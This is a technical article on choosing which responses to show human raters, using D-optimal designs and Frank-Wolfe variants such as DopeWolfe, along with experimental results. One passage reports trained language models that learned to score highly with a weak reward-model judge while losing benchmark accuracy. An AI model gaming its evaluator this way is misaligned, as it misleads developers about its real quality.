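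Zhu and colleagues give a lower bound for pairwise comparisons on the score lost when a developer uses the answers to choose a response to each prompt. For data that cover the best responses to a given degree, no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times √(d/T). The bound takes this coverage as given, so it does not show how much choosing better questions could reduce the loss.

The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem implies that the largest prediction variance is at least d under any fixed design. A pairwise comparison gives at most $zz^\top/4$ of information, so an unbiased estimate must have an expected squared error of at least 4d/T for some question. The d² might therefore be reducible to d, but no further for unbiased estimates. The argument does not cover biased estimates or adaptive questions, and it does not give a lower bound on the ranking loss.

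### Assumptions behind the guarantees

All these results assume that raters' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly. If they don't, the fitted weights converge to the weights that best fit the rankings, and the remaining error does not shrink as T grows. None of the bounds includes a term for this error.

The guarantees also assume that the true scores are a weighted sum of known, fixed features, but developers usually keep training the features as well. Leaving out a feature that influences raters can bias the weights of the others, no matter how many answers the developer collects.

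The constants in the bounds depend strongly on the limits on the lengths of the vectors. If features have length at most L and weights at most B, γ in the bound for full rankings contains the factor exp(−4LB), and the bound on the squared error is proportional to 1/γ². Raising LB from 1 to 3, which lets score gaps reach 6 instead of 2, makes this bound about nine million times larger. The bound for the split estimator grows by a factor of about 1,800.

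Mukherjee and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero, a condition they take from Zhu and colleagues. This makes sense when every item has its own score, but with general features it can exclude the true weights, as it does in the four-response example, where they are (2, 1). Thekumparampil and colleagues do not list this condition among their assumptions.

Finally, the answers must be independent once the questions are fixed. But a small team of annotators may answer thousands of questions, and each annotator has consistent tastes. More answers from the same people average out their momentary mistakes but leave their shared biases in the estimate. Independence also fails when a developer uses early answers to choose later questions, so adaptive methods need their own proofs.

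## How is the design computed when there are trillions of subsets?

A design for ranking ten items out of 100 has to assign a probability to each of 17 trillion subsets. Mukherjee and colleagues computed their designs with CVXPY, a general-purpose optimisation package that needs a variable for every probability. This works for a few hundred questions, but storing 17 trillion probabilities would take about 138 terabytes. An optimal design can give almost all of the subsets a probability of zero, so a developer can start with one or a few subsets and add others only when they improve the design.

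### The Frank-Wolfe method

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method in 1956 that works this way. To maximise log det V, it repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the slope of log det V with respect to the probability of each subset. This slope is the subset's prediction variance, v(S).
2. Find the subset S with the largest slope.
3. Find the share of probability α, between 0 and 1, that gives the largest determinant when moved to S. This step is called a line search.
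4. Multiply all the current probabilities by 1 − α and add α to the probability of S.

The design matrix changes in the same proportions:

$$V_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)V+\alpha A_SA_S^\top$$

For pairwise comparisons, the best α has a formula, where v is the variance of the chosen pair:

$$\alpha=\frac{v-d}{d\,(v-1)}$$

Take the four responses from before, and start with half the questions on A against B and half on A against C, so that the determinant is 1. The first four steps are as follows:

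| Step | Pair chosen | Its variance before the step | Probability moved | Determinant after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D | 13 | 46% | 3.52 |
| 2 | B, C | 5.30 | 38% | 5.75 |
| 3 | A, D | 3.16 | 27% | 6.64 |
| 4 | C, D | 2.94 | 24% | 7.40 |

The method has found all three pairs in the optimal design, whose determinant is 9.14. But the two starting pairs, which the optimal design doesn't use, together still have 19% of the questions.

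Each step adds at most one new subset, so a run that starts from a single subset uses at most 201 subsets after 200 steps. Ordinary gradient methods change many probabilities at once, so they don't keep the number of subsets this small.

Step 2 takes the most computation because it has to check every subset. A subset of ten items contains 45 pairs, and with d features each pair takes about d² multiplications. With 98 features, one search through all the ten-item subsets of 100 items would take 7.5 × 10¹⁸ multiplications, or about 240 years at a billion per second.

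### When to stop

The developer can decide when to stop by using the limit that Kiefer and Wolfowitz gave:

$$\log\det V_{\text{best}}-\log\det V\;\le\;\max_S v(S)-d$$

The right-hand side is called the Frank-Wolfe gap. The method finds the largest variance in step 2 anyway, so the developer can check the gap without extra computation and stop when it is small enough.

A design whose log-determinant is ε below the maximum needs $e^{\varepsilon/d}$ times as many questions as the best design to make the uncertainty region equally small. With $d = 98$ features, a gap of 10 means at most 11% more questions. After the four steps in the table, the gap is 0.37, which means the design needs at most 21% more questions than the best one, and it actually needs 11% more.

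*Analysis of the Frank-Wolfe Method for Convex Composite Optimization* (Zhao and Freund, 2020) proves that the gap falls below ε within about 24d²/ε iterations, after an initial phase whose length depends on the starting design. For 98 features and a gap of 10, that is about 23,000 iterations. The usual proofs for Frank-Wolfe don't apply because they assume that the slope changes at a limited rate, and the slope of log det V grows without limit as det V approaches zero. Zhao and Freund instead use the fact that multiplying V by a constant c always adds d log c to log det V.

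### Older methods and away steps

Statisticians have used methods of this kind since the early 1970s. Valerii Fedorov's algorithm moves probability to the point with the largest variance and chooses the best step size. Henry Wynn's version instead moves a predetermined share that shrinks as the design grows. Zhao and Freund explain that Leonid Khachiyan's 1996 algorithm, which looked different, is Frank-Wolfe with an exact line search.

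Multiplicative methods update all the probabilities together:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(S)=\pi(S)\,\frac{v(S)}{d}$$

The probabilities still add up to 1, because the average variance under the design is d. Subsets with above-average variance gain probability, and those with below-average variance lose it. The update is simple to program, but a subset whose probability starts at zero stays at zero. The developer therefore has to start with a positive probability on every subset that might be useful, which is impossible with 17 trillion subsets.

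Frank-Wolfe removes poor subsets slowly because it can reduce their probabilities only by moving probability to another subset. To fix this, Wolfe proposed the away step, which takes probability from the worst subset in the current design and shares it among the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Corwin Atwood applied this idea to D-optimal designs in 1973.

After the second step in the table, A against B has 17% of the questions and a variance of only 0.43. An away step removes this pair and raises the determinant from 5.75 to 7.69, while the ordinary third step raises it only to 6.64. The method takes the step with the larger slope. Here that is the away step, with a slope of 2 − 0.43 = 1.57, compared with 3.16 − 2 = 1.16 for the ordinary step.

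Zhao (2023), in *New Analysis of An Away-Step Frank-Wolfe Method for Minimizing Logarithmically-Homogeneous Barriers*, proved that with away steps the gap shrinks by roughly a constant factor per iteration (linear convergence). Earlier researchers had seen this in experiments but had proved it only for designs already close to the optimum. In Zhao's experiments, the method reduced the error much faster than other methods that use only slopes, and its designs used far fewer points. His analysis also covers designs with budget limits, such as a cap on the average time that raters spend per question.

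An away step takes little computation even when there are trillions of subsets, because it searches only the subsets already in the design. It doesn't reduce the computation needed to search for new ones.

### How DopeWolfe reduces the work

Thekumparampil and colleagues designed a version of Frank-Wolfe called DopeWolfe for this problem. In each iteration, it draws R subsets at random and picks the one with the largest variance. If that variance is below d, the line search returns α = 0 and the design stays the same. The idea of searching only a random part of the options comes from *Frank-Wolfe with Subsampling Oracle* (Kerdreux, Pedregosa and d'Aspremont, 2018), which also analysed a version with away steps, which DopeWolfe does not use.

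The variance of a subset is the sum of one number for each pair of items in it:

$$D_{ij}=(x_i-x_j)^\top V^{-1}(x_i-x_j)$$

DopeWolfe calculates and stores all the $D_{ij}$ once per iteration. With 100 items there are 4,950 values, and the variance of any ten-item subset is a sum of 45 of them.

For example, if all four triples of the four responses are equally likely, the six stored numbers are as follows:

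| Pair | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D_{ij}$ | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

The triple A, C, D has the largest total, 2.59. The line search moves all the probability to it, so one step reaches the D-optimal design for triples.

Caching alone makes a full search practical for short rankings. With 100 items there are about 75 million subsets of five, and adding up ten numbers for each takes less than a second at a billion additions per second. For subsets of ten, the same search would take nine days per iteration, so random search is needed for longer rankings.

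The line search has to calculate the determinant for many values of α. For each value, DopeWolfe uses

$$\log\det V_{\text{new}}-\log\det V=d\log(1-\alpha)+\log\det\!\left(I+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}A_S^\top V^{-1}A_S\right)$$

The matrix on the right has one row and one column per pair in the subset, so for triples it is 3 × 3 even if there are hundreds of features. DopeWolfe finds the best α by golden-section search, which compares the determinant at two points inside the current interval and discards the part that cannot contain the maximum. The points are spaced so that one of them can be reused in the next round, and each round makes the interval 1.618 times shorter. Thekumparampil and colleagues reach a precision of 10⁻¹⁶ in 76 rounds. They also note that the eigenvalues of $A_S^\top V^{-1}A_S$ could be computed once and used to evaluate every α, although this may be less numerically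 stable. *Secant Line Search for Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* (Hendrych, Pokutta and colleagues, 2025) offers another option, a secant method it describes as equally effective as a full line search with much less computation.

After choosing α, DopeWolfe needs the inverse of the new V. It corrects the old inverse with the Woodbury formula instead of starting again:

$$V_{\text{new}}^{-1}=W-WB\,(I+B^\top WB)^{-1}B^\top W,\qquad W=\frac{V^{-1}}{1-\alpha},\quad B=\sqrt{\alpha}\,A_S$$

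The only new matrix to invert again has one row and one column per pair.

DopeWolfe stores only the probabilities that are not zero. It identifies each subset by a unique number, which it can calculate without listing the subsets. With items numbered from 0, for instance, the triple {2, 5, 7} gets the number

$$\binom{7}{3}+\binom{5}{2}+\binom{2}{1}=35+10+2=47$$

The next table compares the computational requirements, where r = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs in a subset and t is the number of iterations so far. The last column gives approximate values for N = 100, K = 10, d = 98 and R = 100,000.

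| Task in each iteration | Direct calculation | DopeWolfe | Example, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the subset | $\binom{N}{K}\,r\,d^2$ | $N^2d^2+R\,r$ | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ → 52 million |
| Test one value of α | $d^3$ | $r^3+r\,d^2$ | 940,000 → 520,000 |
| Number of values tested, for precision p | $1/p$ | $\log(1/p)$ | 10¹⁶ → 76 |
| Update the inverse | $d^3$ | $r^3+r\,d^2$ | 940,000 → 520,000 |
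| Store the design | $\binom{N}{K}$ | t | 17 trillion → 201 after 200 iterations |

Caching and random search account for most of the savings. The matrix shortcuts help a lot when r is much smaller than d, but for rankings of ten items r is 45, and they save less than half the work. A developer could do better by using each item's difference from the subset's average, $\bar x_S$, instead of the differences between items:

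$$A_SA_S^\top=K\sum_{i\in S}(x_i-\bar x_S)(x_i-\bar x_S)^\top$$

This replaces the 45 columns with ten and reduces the 520,000 operations to about 97,000.

The abstract of the ICML 2025 version gives a much simpler cost of O(N² + K²) per iteration. The preprint's full formula is

$$O\!\left(N^2d^2+RK^2+(r^3+rd^2)\log(1/p)+t\right)$$

The two formulas agree if we treat d, R, the precision and the number of iterations as constants and r is no larger than d. This is probably why they differ, though Thekumparampil and colleagues do not say in the abstract which factors they leave out. The simpler formula shows that computation time no longer grows exponentially with K, but it is a poor guide to the number of operations. In the example, N² + K² is about 10,000, while the full formula gives roughly 90 million operations, mainly because of the factor d² and the line search.

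### The convergence theorem and the actual runs

Thekumparampil and colleagues proved that the design's expected shortfall in log det V is at most ε after

$$O\!\left(\max\!\left(1,\binom{N}{K}\Big/R\right)\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

iterations. Kerdreux and colleagues had shown that random search can work for smooth functions, and this theorem extends the result to log det V by adapting Zhao and Freund's argument. The price of random search is the factor $\binom{N}{K}/R$. For ten items out of 100 and R = 100,000, this factor is about 173 million, so the theorem allows for trillions of iterations.

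The experiments needed far fewer iterations. Thekumparampil and colleagues ran DopeWolfe on two question-answering datasets, BEIR-COVID and TREC-DL, with 100 answers per question. They report convergence in 200 iterations for BEIR-COVID and 1,500 for TREC-DL. They give one number for each dataset, not for each K, and do not say how they judged convergence.

The theorem is so pessimistic because its proof relies only on iterations whose random sample contains the very best subset. With 17 trillion subsets, the chance of this happening even once in 1,500 iterations is less than one in 100,000. But moving some probability to any subset with a variance above d raises the determinant, and the best of 100,000 random subsets has a 95% chance of being in the top 0.003%. About 500 million subsets could still be better, but many of them are similar, because every ten-item subset has 900 neighbours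 that share nine of its items, and replacing one item often changes the variance only a little.

BEIR-COVID is also unusually easy. Its 100 answers have 98 features, almost enough to give every answer its own score. If each answer had its own score and all subsets were equally likely, every subset would have a variance of N − 1, or 99. Using fewer features can only reduce these variances, so none exceeds 99 with the actual features. Their average is 98, which puts the best subset at most 1% above average. Near the optimum, most random subsets are therefore almost as good as the best one.

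Uniform sampling therefore also has a Frank-Wolfe gap of at most 1 on BEIR-COVID. Given enough questions, it would need only about 1% more than the D-optimal design to reach the same volume of uncertainty. TREC-DL has 78 features, so the best subset can be up to 27% above average under uniform sampling. This may partly explain why DopeWolfe needed more iterations there.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these runs, because it assumes the starting design gives information about every direction in feature space. Thekumparampil and colleagues started from a single random subset, which covers at most K − 1 directions. To make V invertible, they added 10⁻⁶ times the identity matrix. Differences along the uncovered directions then have very large values of $D_{ij}$, so the first iterations tend to select subsets that cover new directions. The effect of the added matrix fades because each step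 multiplies it by 1 − α.

Random search also cannot evaluate the stopping test, which requires the largest variance among all subsets. The largest variance in a sample may be smaller. If no sampled subset has a variance above d, either the design is optimal or the sample has missed the subsets that would improve it. A developer who stops at that point has no guarantee of how close the design is to the best one.

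### Looking for the most spread-out subset

Because $D_{ij}$ is a squared distance, there is a more systematic way to search. Let $y_i=V^{-1/2}x_i$ be the features of item i after rescaling by the current design. Then $D_{ij}$ is the ordinary squared distance between $y_i$ and $y_j$, and

$$v(S)=\sum_{i<j;\;i,j\in S}\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2=K\sum_{i\in S}\lVert y_i-\bar y_S\rVert^2$$

where $\bar y_S$ is the average of the points in the subset. The best subset is therefore the most spread-out set of K items, with distances measured along each direction in proportion to how uncertain the current design leaves it.

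However, a set can be spread out in this sense and still contain near-duplicates. If the points lie along a line, the sum of squared distances is largest when nearly all the items come from the two ends. A rater might then see five very similar responses of one kind and five of another.

Choosing a set of items that are far apart is a standard problem called diversity maximisation, which also arises when a search engine tries to show varied results. No fast exact method is known for arbitrary distances, but simple approximate methods exist. A greedy algorithm starts with the two items that are farthest apart and keeps adding the item with the greatest total distance to those already chosen. Local search then tries to improve the result by swapping items. Replacing item i in the set with item j from outside it changes the variance by

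$$D(j,S)-D_{ij}-D(i,S)$$

where D(i, S) is the sum of the distances from item i to the items in S. The algorithm makes the best swap, updates these sums, and repeats until no swap helps.

With 100 items and K = 10, there are 900 possible swaps to check at each step. Once the distances are stored, a search that makes 20 swaps takes tens of thousands of operations, while adding up the distances for 100,000 random subsets takes 4.5 million.

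Local search also comes with a guarantee. Let S be a set that no swap can improve and S* the best set, and suppose first that they have no items in common. Adding up the changes from all K² swaps between the two sets gives

$$\left(1-\frac1K\right)\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S^*}D_{ij}\le 2\,v(S)$$

For squared distances, the double sum is at least v(S) + v(S*), because it equals this amount plus K² times the squared distance between the two averages. Rearranging gives

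$$v(S)\ge\frac{K-1}{K+1}\,v(S^*)$$

The same bound holds when the sets share items, though the proof is slightly longer. For K = 10, local search always finds a set with at least 82% of the largest possible variance. The guarantee is weaker for short rankings, at 50% for K = 3, but a full search is feasible for those.

The bound also provides a stopping test that the developer can actually calculate. If local search ends with a variance of v(S), no subset's variance exceeds v(S) × (K + 1)/(K − 1), so

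$$\log\det V_{\text{best}}-\log\det V\le\frac{K+1}{K-1}\,v(S)-d$$

Suppose K = 10 and local search finds no subset with a variance above d. The right-hand side is then at most 2d/9, so the design needs at most 25% more questions than the best one. The developer could try to improve the design by starting local search from several sets or by adding random subsets to the search. The preprint does not test local search, so we don't know how much better it would do than DopeWolfe's random search.

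### Run times and the remaining cost

Thekumparampil and colleagues ran DopeWolfe on the 161,700 possible triples of 100 BEIR-COVID answers, using 100 features. DopeWolfe took 1,647 seconds for 1,000 iterations on a machine with 128 virtual processors and a terabyte of memory. They say about 100 iterations, or 165 seconds, usually gave similar results.

They compared DopeWolfe with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups similar subsets so that the developer can ask about a representative of each group. One run of DBSCAN took between 37 and 3,397 seconds, depending on the distance threshold for counting two subsets as similar. Trying all six thresholds took 4,927 seconds. A single run with a low threshold was faster than 100 iterations of DopeWolfe, but the developer wouldn't know in advance which threshold to use. Another clustering method, m-medoids, failed on a larger dataset because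 it needed at least two terabytes of memory.

Each iteration on the triples requires around 50 million operations, which should take about 0.05 seconds at a billion operations per second. The measured time was 1.65 seconds, so most of it was probably software overhead. The preprint gives no run time for subsets of ten, but by the formulas above, each iteration would need a little less than twice as many operations as for triples. If the time grew in proportion, 1,500 iterations would take somewhat more than an hour, which is short compared with weeks of labelling.

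For larger collections, the main obstacle is the N²d² cost of recalculating the distances. With 10,000 items and 100 features, this takes about 500 billion operations per iteration. A developer can reduce the cost by first calculating the matrix

$$G=XV^{-1}X^\top$$

where X has one row of features per item. The distances then follow from $D_{ij}=G_{ii}+G_{jj}-2G_{ij}$. This takes on the order of Nd² + N²d operations, or about 10 billion in the example.

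Updating G after each step takes even less computation. Apart from a change of scale, the new inverse of V differs from the old one by a matrix of rank at most K − 1, so the developer can calculate the correction to G from G's current entries in about N²K operations, regardless of the number of features. For 10,000 items and K = 10, that is about a billion operations.

Storing the distances between 10,000 items still takes about 50 million numbers, and this count grows with the square of the number of items. In chatbot training, however, the developer only needs distances between responses to the same prompt. One experiment used 30,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, each with seven answers. Storing the distances between all 210,000 answers would take 22 billion numbers, but only 630,000 pairs belong to the same question.

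## How much labelling has been saved in experiments?

In simulations, D-optimal designs have matched the accuracy of other methods with 40% to 70% fewer questions. Similar designs have also done well on neural reward models, but in a 2026 test on language models, another kind of active selection brought almost no benefit. The main studies all used simulated, stored or machine-made answers, so nobody has yet measured how much a D-optimal design saves when people do the labelling.

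### The first simulations

Mukherjee and colleagues tested their design on three collections of questions, in which each question had a fixed list of answers to rank. They invented the first collection, which had 400 questions with four answers each, and described every question and answer by six random numbers. The second had 2,000 questions from Nectar, with five answers each, and the third had 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, with two answers each.

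The experiments on real texts used an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. A random projection reduced the model's 768 numbers per text to ten for Nectar and six for the two dialogue collections. The features of an answer were the products of each question number with each answer number, which gave 100 features for Nectar and 36 for the dialogues. With products, the same property of an answer can count in its favour for one question and against it for another.

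The raters were simulated too. For the two real datasets, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a Plackett-Luce model to the stored preferences, treated the fitted weights as the true ones, and drew new rankings from that model. For the invented collection, they drew the true weights at random. Each method then selected questions, estimated the weights from the simulated rankings, and ordered the answers to every question in the collection. The ranking loss was the average number of wrongly ordered pairs per list, over 100 runs.

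They compared the D-optimal design with four alternatives:

- uniform sampling
- a design that describes each list by the average of its answers' features
- a clustering method that groups similar lists and asks about the centre of each group
- Active Preference Optimization, which asks about the most uncertain pair

The D-optimal design had the lowest loss in all three tests. The table shows how many questions it needed to match the lowest loss of the closest alternatives.

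| Collection | Answers per question | Features | Closest alternatives | Their questions | D-optimal questions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 4 | 36 | Uniform, average features, Active Preference Optimization | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| Nectar | 5 | 100 | Active Preference Optimization | 500 | 150 | 70% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 2 | 36 | Uniform, average features, Active Preference Optimization | 1,000 | 300 | 70% |

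In a fourth test, simulated raters scored the answers instead of ranking them. The methods finished in the same order, with the same three alternatives close behind.

The reduction in mistakes is smaller than the reduction in questions. Most late mistakes are between items with nearly equal scores, so their number falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions asked. A method that needs 300 questions where another needs 1,000 would therefore make about 45% fewer mistakes if both asked the same number. For the invented collection, the reduction would be about 23%.

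On Nectar, part of the saving may come from collecting more information per question. Active Preference Optimization works with pairs, so Mukherjee and colleagues split each list of five into ten pairs before applying it. Each of its questions therefore seems to have produced one comparison, while each question in the D-optimal design produced a ranking of five, which is worth about five pairwise answers when scores are nearly equal. The dialogue test is fairer because every question in it had two responses.

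The 40% saving on the invented collection is surprisingly large. Its question and answer vectors point in random directions, so uniform sampling already covers the 36 dimensions almost evenly. A design can improve on uniform sampling mainly by choosing lists whose four answers differ most from one another. If the scores are nearly equal and there are many answers, this would save only about a quarter of the questions. The small budget or random variation between runs may explain the rest. Embeddings of real text are usually spread much less evenly, which fits the larger savings on the other two collections.

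### Choosing subsets from a hundred answers

Thekumparampil and colleagues tested designs that also choose which answers to show together. They took one question with 100 answers from each of BEIR-COVID and TREC-DL, and 30,000 questions with seven answers each from Nectar. Their first experiment again used simulated rankings, with random weights on 100 features. They requested between 100 and 1,000 rankings of two or three answers each, and also tested rankings of four answers on BEIR-COVID and TREC-DL.

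DopeWolfe's designs gave the lowest ranking loss on every dataset, averaged over 100 runs. Thekumparampil and colleagues plot the losses as curves and describe the reduction in sample size on Nectar as "an order of magnitude".

One of the clustering methods, DBSCAN, did no better than uniform sampling and sometimes did worse. It picks representatives from dense groups of similar subsets, whereas a D-optimal design favours subsets with unusually large feature differences, which are often far from any dense group. DBSCAN's settings may also have contributed, because Thekumparampil and colleagues chose the distance threshold that left the fewest subsets, not necessarily the one with the lowest loss. They gave the other clustering method, m-medoids, an advantage by supplying the number of subsets DopeWolfe had used. Neither clustering method was consistently better than the other.

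The single-question problems were also easier than most problems with 100 features. Each feature is the product of one of ten numbers describing the question and one of ten describing the answer. With only one question, the question numbers never change, so the answers can differ in only ten independent directions. The simulated tests on BEIR-COVID and TREC-DL therefore had, in effect, ten weights to estimate from up to 1,000 rankings.

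The second experiment used the rankings of all 100 answers stored in BEIR-COVID and TREC-DL. Thekumparampil and colleagues switched to a richer embedding with 1,024 numbers per text and reduced it to 98 features for BEIR-COVID and 78 for TREC-DL. They chose the subsets with the highest probabilities in the design, 25 for BEIR-COVID and 500 for TREC-DL, instead of drawing subsets from it at random. For each query, they took the subset's order from the stored ranking.

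DopeWolfe again had a lower ranking loss than uniform sampling for every subset size, averaged over ten trials. The clustering methods could not handle so many subsets. Because the budget was fixed, this experiment doesn't show how many extra questions uniform sampling would have needed to reach the same loss.

The D-optimal design's advantage on BEIR-COVID is probably due to the small budget. With enough questions, uniform sampling would do almost as well. But 25 random subsets of ten leave out about seven of the 100 answers on average, and rankings of the other answers don't show where those seven belong. Twenty-five well-chosen subsets can include every answer at least twice.

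### What the simulations leave out

Simulated raters follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly, and their preferences depend only on the features the developer uses. No relevant features are missing from the fitted model and the raters' tastes don't change, so more answers bring the model closer to their true preferences. With real raters, the savings could be smaller, or possibly larger if some important features are rare in the data.

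The stored rankings in the second DopeWolfe experiment avoid part of this problem, because they did not come from the fitted model. But they contain no noise, so asking the same question twice gives the same answer. Much of the purpose of a design is to set how often to repeat a question when raters contradict one another, and this experiment could not test that. Thekumparampil and colleagues also chose the 1,024-number embedding to make the features rich enough to represent the true ranking. A developer with a new kind of task cannot count on having such features. BEIR-COVID also has many tied answers, so they split its rankings into pairs before fitting the model.

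The simulations used only 36 to 100 features, while the language models in the table by Liu and colleagues have between 768 and 12,288. In the dialogue test, the D-optimal design used 300 comparisons for 36 weights, or about eight per weight. At that ratio, the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B would mean about 34,000 comparisons. The savings might grow in proportion, but these experiments don't show that they would.

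The savings so far are small in absolute terms. The largest in the table is 700 comparisons, which would cost about $900 at $1.30 each. Mukherjee and colleagues list applying the method to reward models for language models as future work.

### Neural reward models

A neural reward model learns its own features during training. Its last layer still computes a weighted sum, so a developer can treat that layer's inputs as the features and build a design from them. After each round of answers, the developer retrains the whole network and recalculates the features.

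Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested this approach on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with responses and embeddings from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their reward model was a small network with three hidden layers that took an embedding of the prompt and response as input. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so there were 22,500 possible pairs, and they kept 20,000 at random. They then used each selection method to choose 125 to 1,000 of these for labelling.

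Finding the batch with the largest determinant would mean comparing an enormous number of possible batches, so Shen and colleagues use an approximation. They start from the information that all the candidate pairs would give together and calculate how much each pair contributes. If $z_i$ is the difference in last-layer features for pair i, and $\hat p_i$ is the current model's prediction that raters will prefer the first response, the pair's score is

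$$\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,z_i^\top M^{-1}z_i,\qquad M=\sum_j \hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)\,z_jz_j^\top$$

The sum runs over all candidates. The method selects the pairs with the highest scores, or draws pairs with probability proportional to their scores. Each score is the slope that Frank-Wolfe would calculate in its first step from a uniform design. But Frank-Wolfe recalculates the slopes after every step, while this method picks the whole batch at once, so the batch can contain several pairs that give much the same information. A second version also counts the information from earlier rounds, which makes it less likely to ask questions similar to ones raters have already answered.

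An existing reward model provided both the labels and the true scores. Shen and colleagues used 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each to test each reward model they trained, measuring how well it ranked the responses and how good its top-ranked response was. They ran each experiment five times. Their two D-optimal methods did better and varied less between runs than the six alternatives, which included random selection, choosing the pairs whose outcome was least certain, and choosing the pairs with the largest predicted score gap. The paper presents the results as curves, so the share of labels saved depends on which point on the curves one uses.

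Another of the weaker methods chose pairs by their feature differences alone, as Mukherjee and colleagues do. The factor p(1 − p) therefore seems to have helped here, although it brought no clear benefit when Mukherjee and colleagues estimated it only once. Shen and colleagues updated it after every round. The features in their network also change between rounds, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

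Smaller batches gave better results. With 125 pairs per round, the model used to choose pairs is more up to date, and each batch is less likely to contain near-duplicates. Retraining took only a few minutes with 10,000 labels because the language model that produced the embeddings stayed fixed.

All the methods also improved when pairs could combine responses to different prompts. The 500 prompts in a round have 5,000 responses, which form about 12.5 million pairs, compared with 22,500 when both responses must share a prompt. A reward model can compare responses to different prompts easily because it gives each one a score. A person would have to decide whether a recipe answers its question better than a legal summary answers another, which may be slower and less reliable.

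Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach depends on good embeddings. They suspect that it works because the embeddings of large language models are already close to features whose weighted sum can describe preferences. If so, it might do worse on subjects where the language model's embeddings are poor.

D-optimal designs have also become a baseline for newer methods. Zhao and Jun trained the last layer of a reward model on Anthropic's data in batches of 50 questions, then used the model to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. They evaluated these choices with two larger reward models. Their own method led to better choices than a D-optimal design did, but its advantage over selective sampling, another active method, was larger.

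### When random selection did as well

The clearest negative result comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They tested active selection in online direct preference optimisation. In this method, the language model keeps generating new responses, a judge compares some of them, and training continues on the results. They tested four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, using data on helpfulness, harmlessness and following instructions. The judges ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5.

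Their active method first selects the prompts for which the language model's responses are most varied, measured by how low a probability the model assigns to its own responses. From the responses to those prompts, it then selects the pairs whose scores differ most under the model being trained. Oh and colleagues compared this with picking pairs at random, using the same number of labels.

Active selection did little or nothing to increase how often the trained model's responses beat the original model's. With a strong reward model as the judge, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model won about 50% to 60% of these comparisons under both methods. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3 did worse under active selection. Each cycle of selecting and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection.

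Oh and colleagues did not test D-optimal designs, so their results provide little evidence about them. Their method selects comparisons with large predicted gaps, where the answer is easiest to guess and the factor p(1 − p) is smallest. Shen and colleagues included selecting for large gaps among their eight methods, and it did worse than the D-optimal ones. Oh and colleagues list as a limitation that methods designed to select diverse data might behave differently.

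Their explanation could still apply to other selection methods. A pretrained language model may need only a little adjustment, and almost any sample of its own responses may be enough to provide it. Win rates against the original model were 50% to 60%, where 50% means no improvement, so training itself had not changed performance much. When even a good set of labels brings only a small gain, choosing better questions can add little.

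Active selection did help when training was unstable. On the harmlessness data, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model sometimes lost much of its general ability under random selection. Its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another. The standard deviations were about 15 points because only some runs collapsed. Under active selection, the average changes were below half a point. The benefit was much smaller for the other models, and it did not raise win rates.

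The win rates were not always trustworthy. When a weak reward model acted as the judge, some trained models won over 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than ten points. They had learned to produce answers that the judge scored highly, without becoming better models. A selection method could therefore look efficient in a test that reports only win rates, even if it only helps a language model get high scores from a flawed judge faster.

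*ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes another selection method for direct preference optimisation, reports that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger language models than on smaller ones. It also predicts that they will perform alike on very noisy data. Noise could be important with human raters, whose labels conflict far more often than those from a single reward model.

Das and colleagues also used existing models as raters in their earlier experiments, where active selection clearly beat random selection. But they chose pairs by feature uncertainty, which is much closer to a D-optimal design than choosing pairs by score gap.

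### Where savings are most likely

Savings are largest when some directions in feature space appear in few of the candidate questions. A developer can check for this before labelling starts by dividing the largest prediction variance under uniform sampling by d, but a single odd response can make the result high. The developer should therefore also compare the average prediction variance under uniform sampling and the D-optimal design, because the ranking loss averages over all pairs.

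The benefit also depends on the budget. In the earlier example with 100 pairs, one of which was unlike the others, uniform sampling selects the rare pair about ten times in every 1,000 questions. If its true score gap is 1, the majority of ten raters will choose the wrong item about 7% of the time, counting ties as half. After 10,000 questions, about 100 raters will have compared that pair, and the probability of a wrong order is below one in 10,000. A D-optimal design would still give a more precise estimate, but it would almost never change the order. With a very small budget, there may be too few answers to fit all the weights under either method, especially if there are thousands of features.

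A larger and more varied pool of candidates gives a design more to choose from. Shen and colleagues selected as few as one pair in 160 from each round's candidates. A developer who plans to label most of the pool will end up with nearly the same data whichever selection method they use. The same is true if all the responses come from one model and are very similar. Generating more responses usually costs far less than having people judge them, so the developer can enlarge the pool before paying for labels.

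The features also need to be relevant to people's preferences. A D-optimal design will devote questions to a direction whether or not it affects preferences. In the simulations with random weights, every feature was relevant, so this could not waste many questions. In a reward model with 4,096 features, many directions may reflect wording or formatting that raters barely notice. Random sampling uses fewer questions on such directions if they vary little in the data. Reducing the number of features first can help, but it may also remove something that raters care about.

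Broken responses can also have unusual features. A reply that switches language halfway or repeats a sentence fifty times may be far from all the others, so a design based on feature differences will tend to select it. Nearly every rater will reject it, so the answer will be of little use. The factor p(1 − p) reduces this problem once the model has learned to give such responses low scores, and a developer can filter out obvious failures before computing the first design.

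Computing time matters less when people provide the labels. Oh and colleagues used automated judges, so a developer in their position could use the extra computing time to get more labels instead. With human raters, a few minutes of computation are easy to justify if they save even a few hundred answers.

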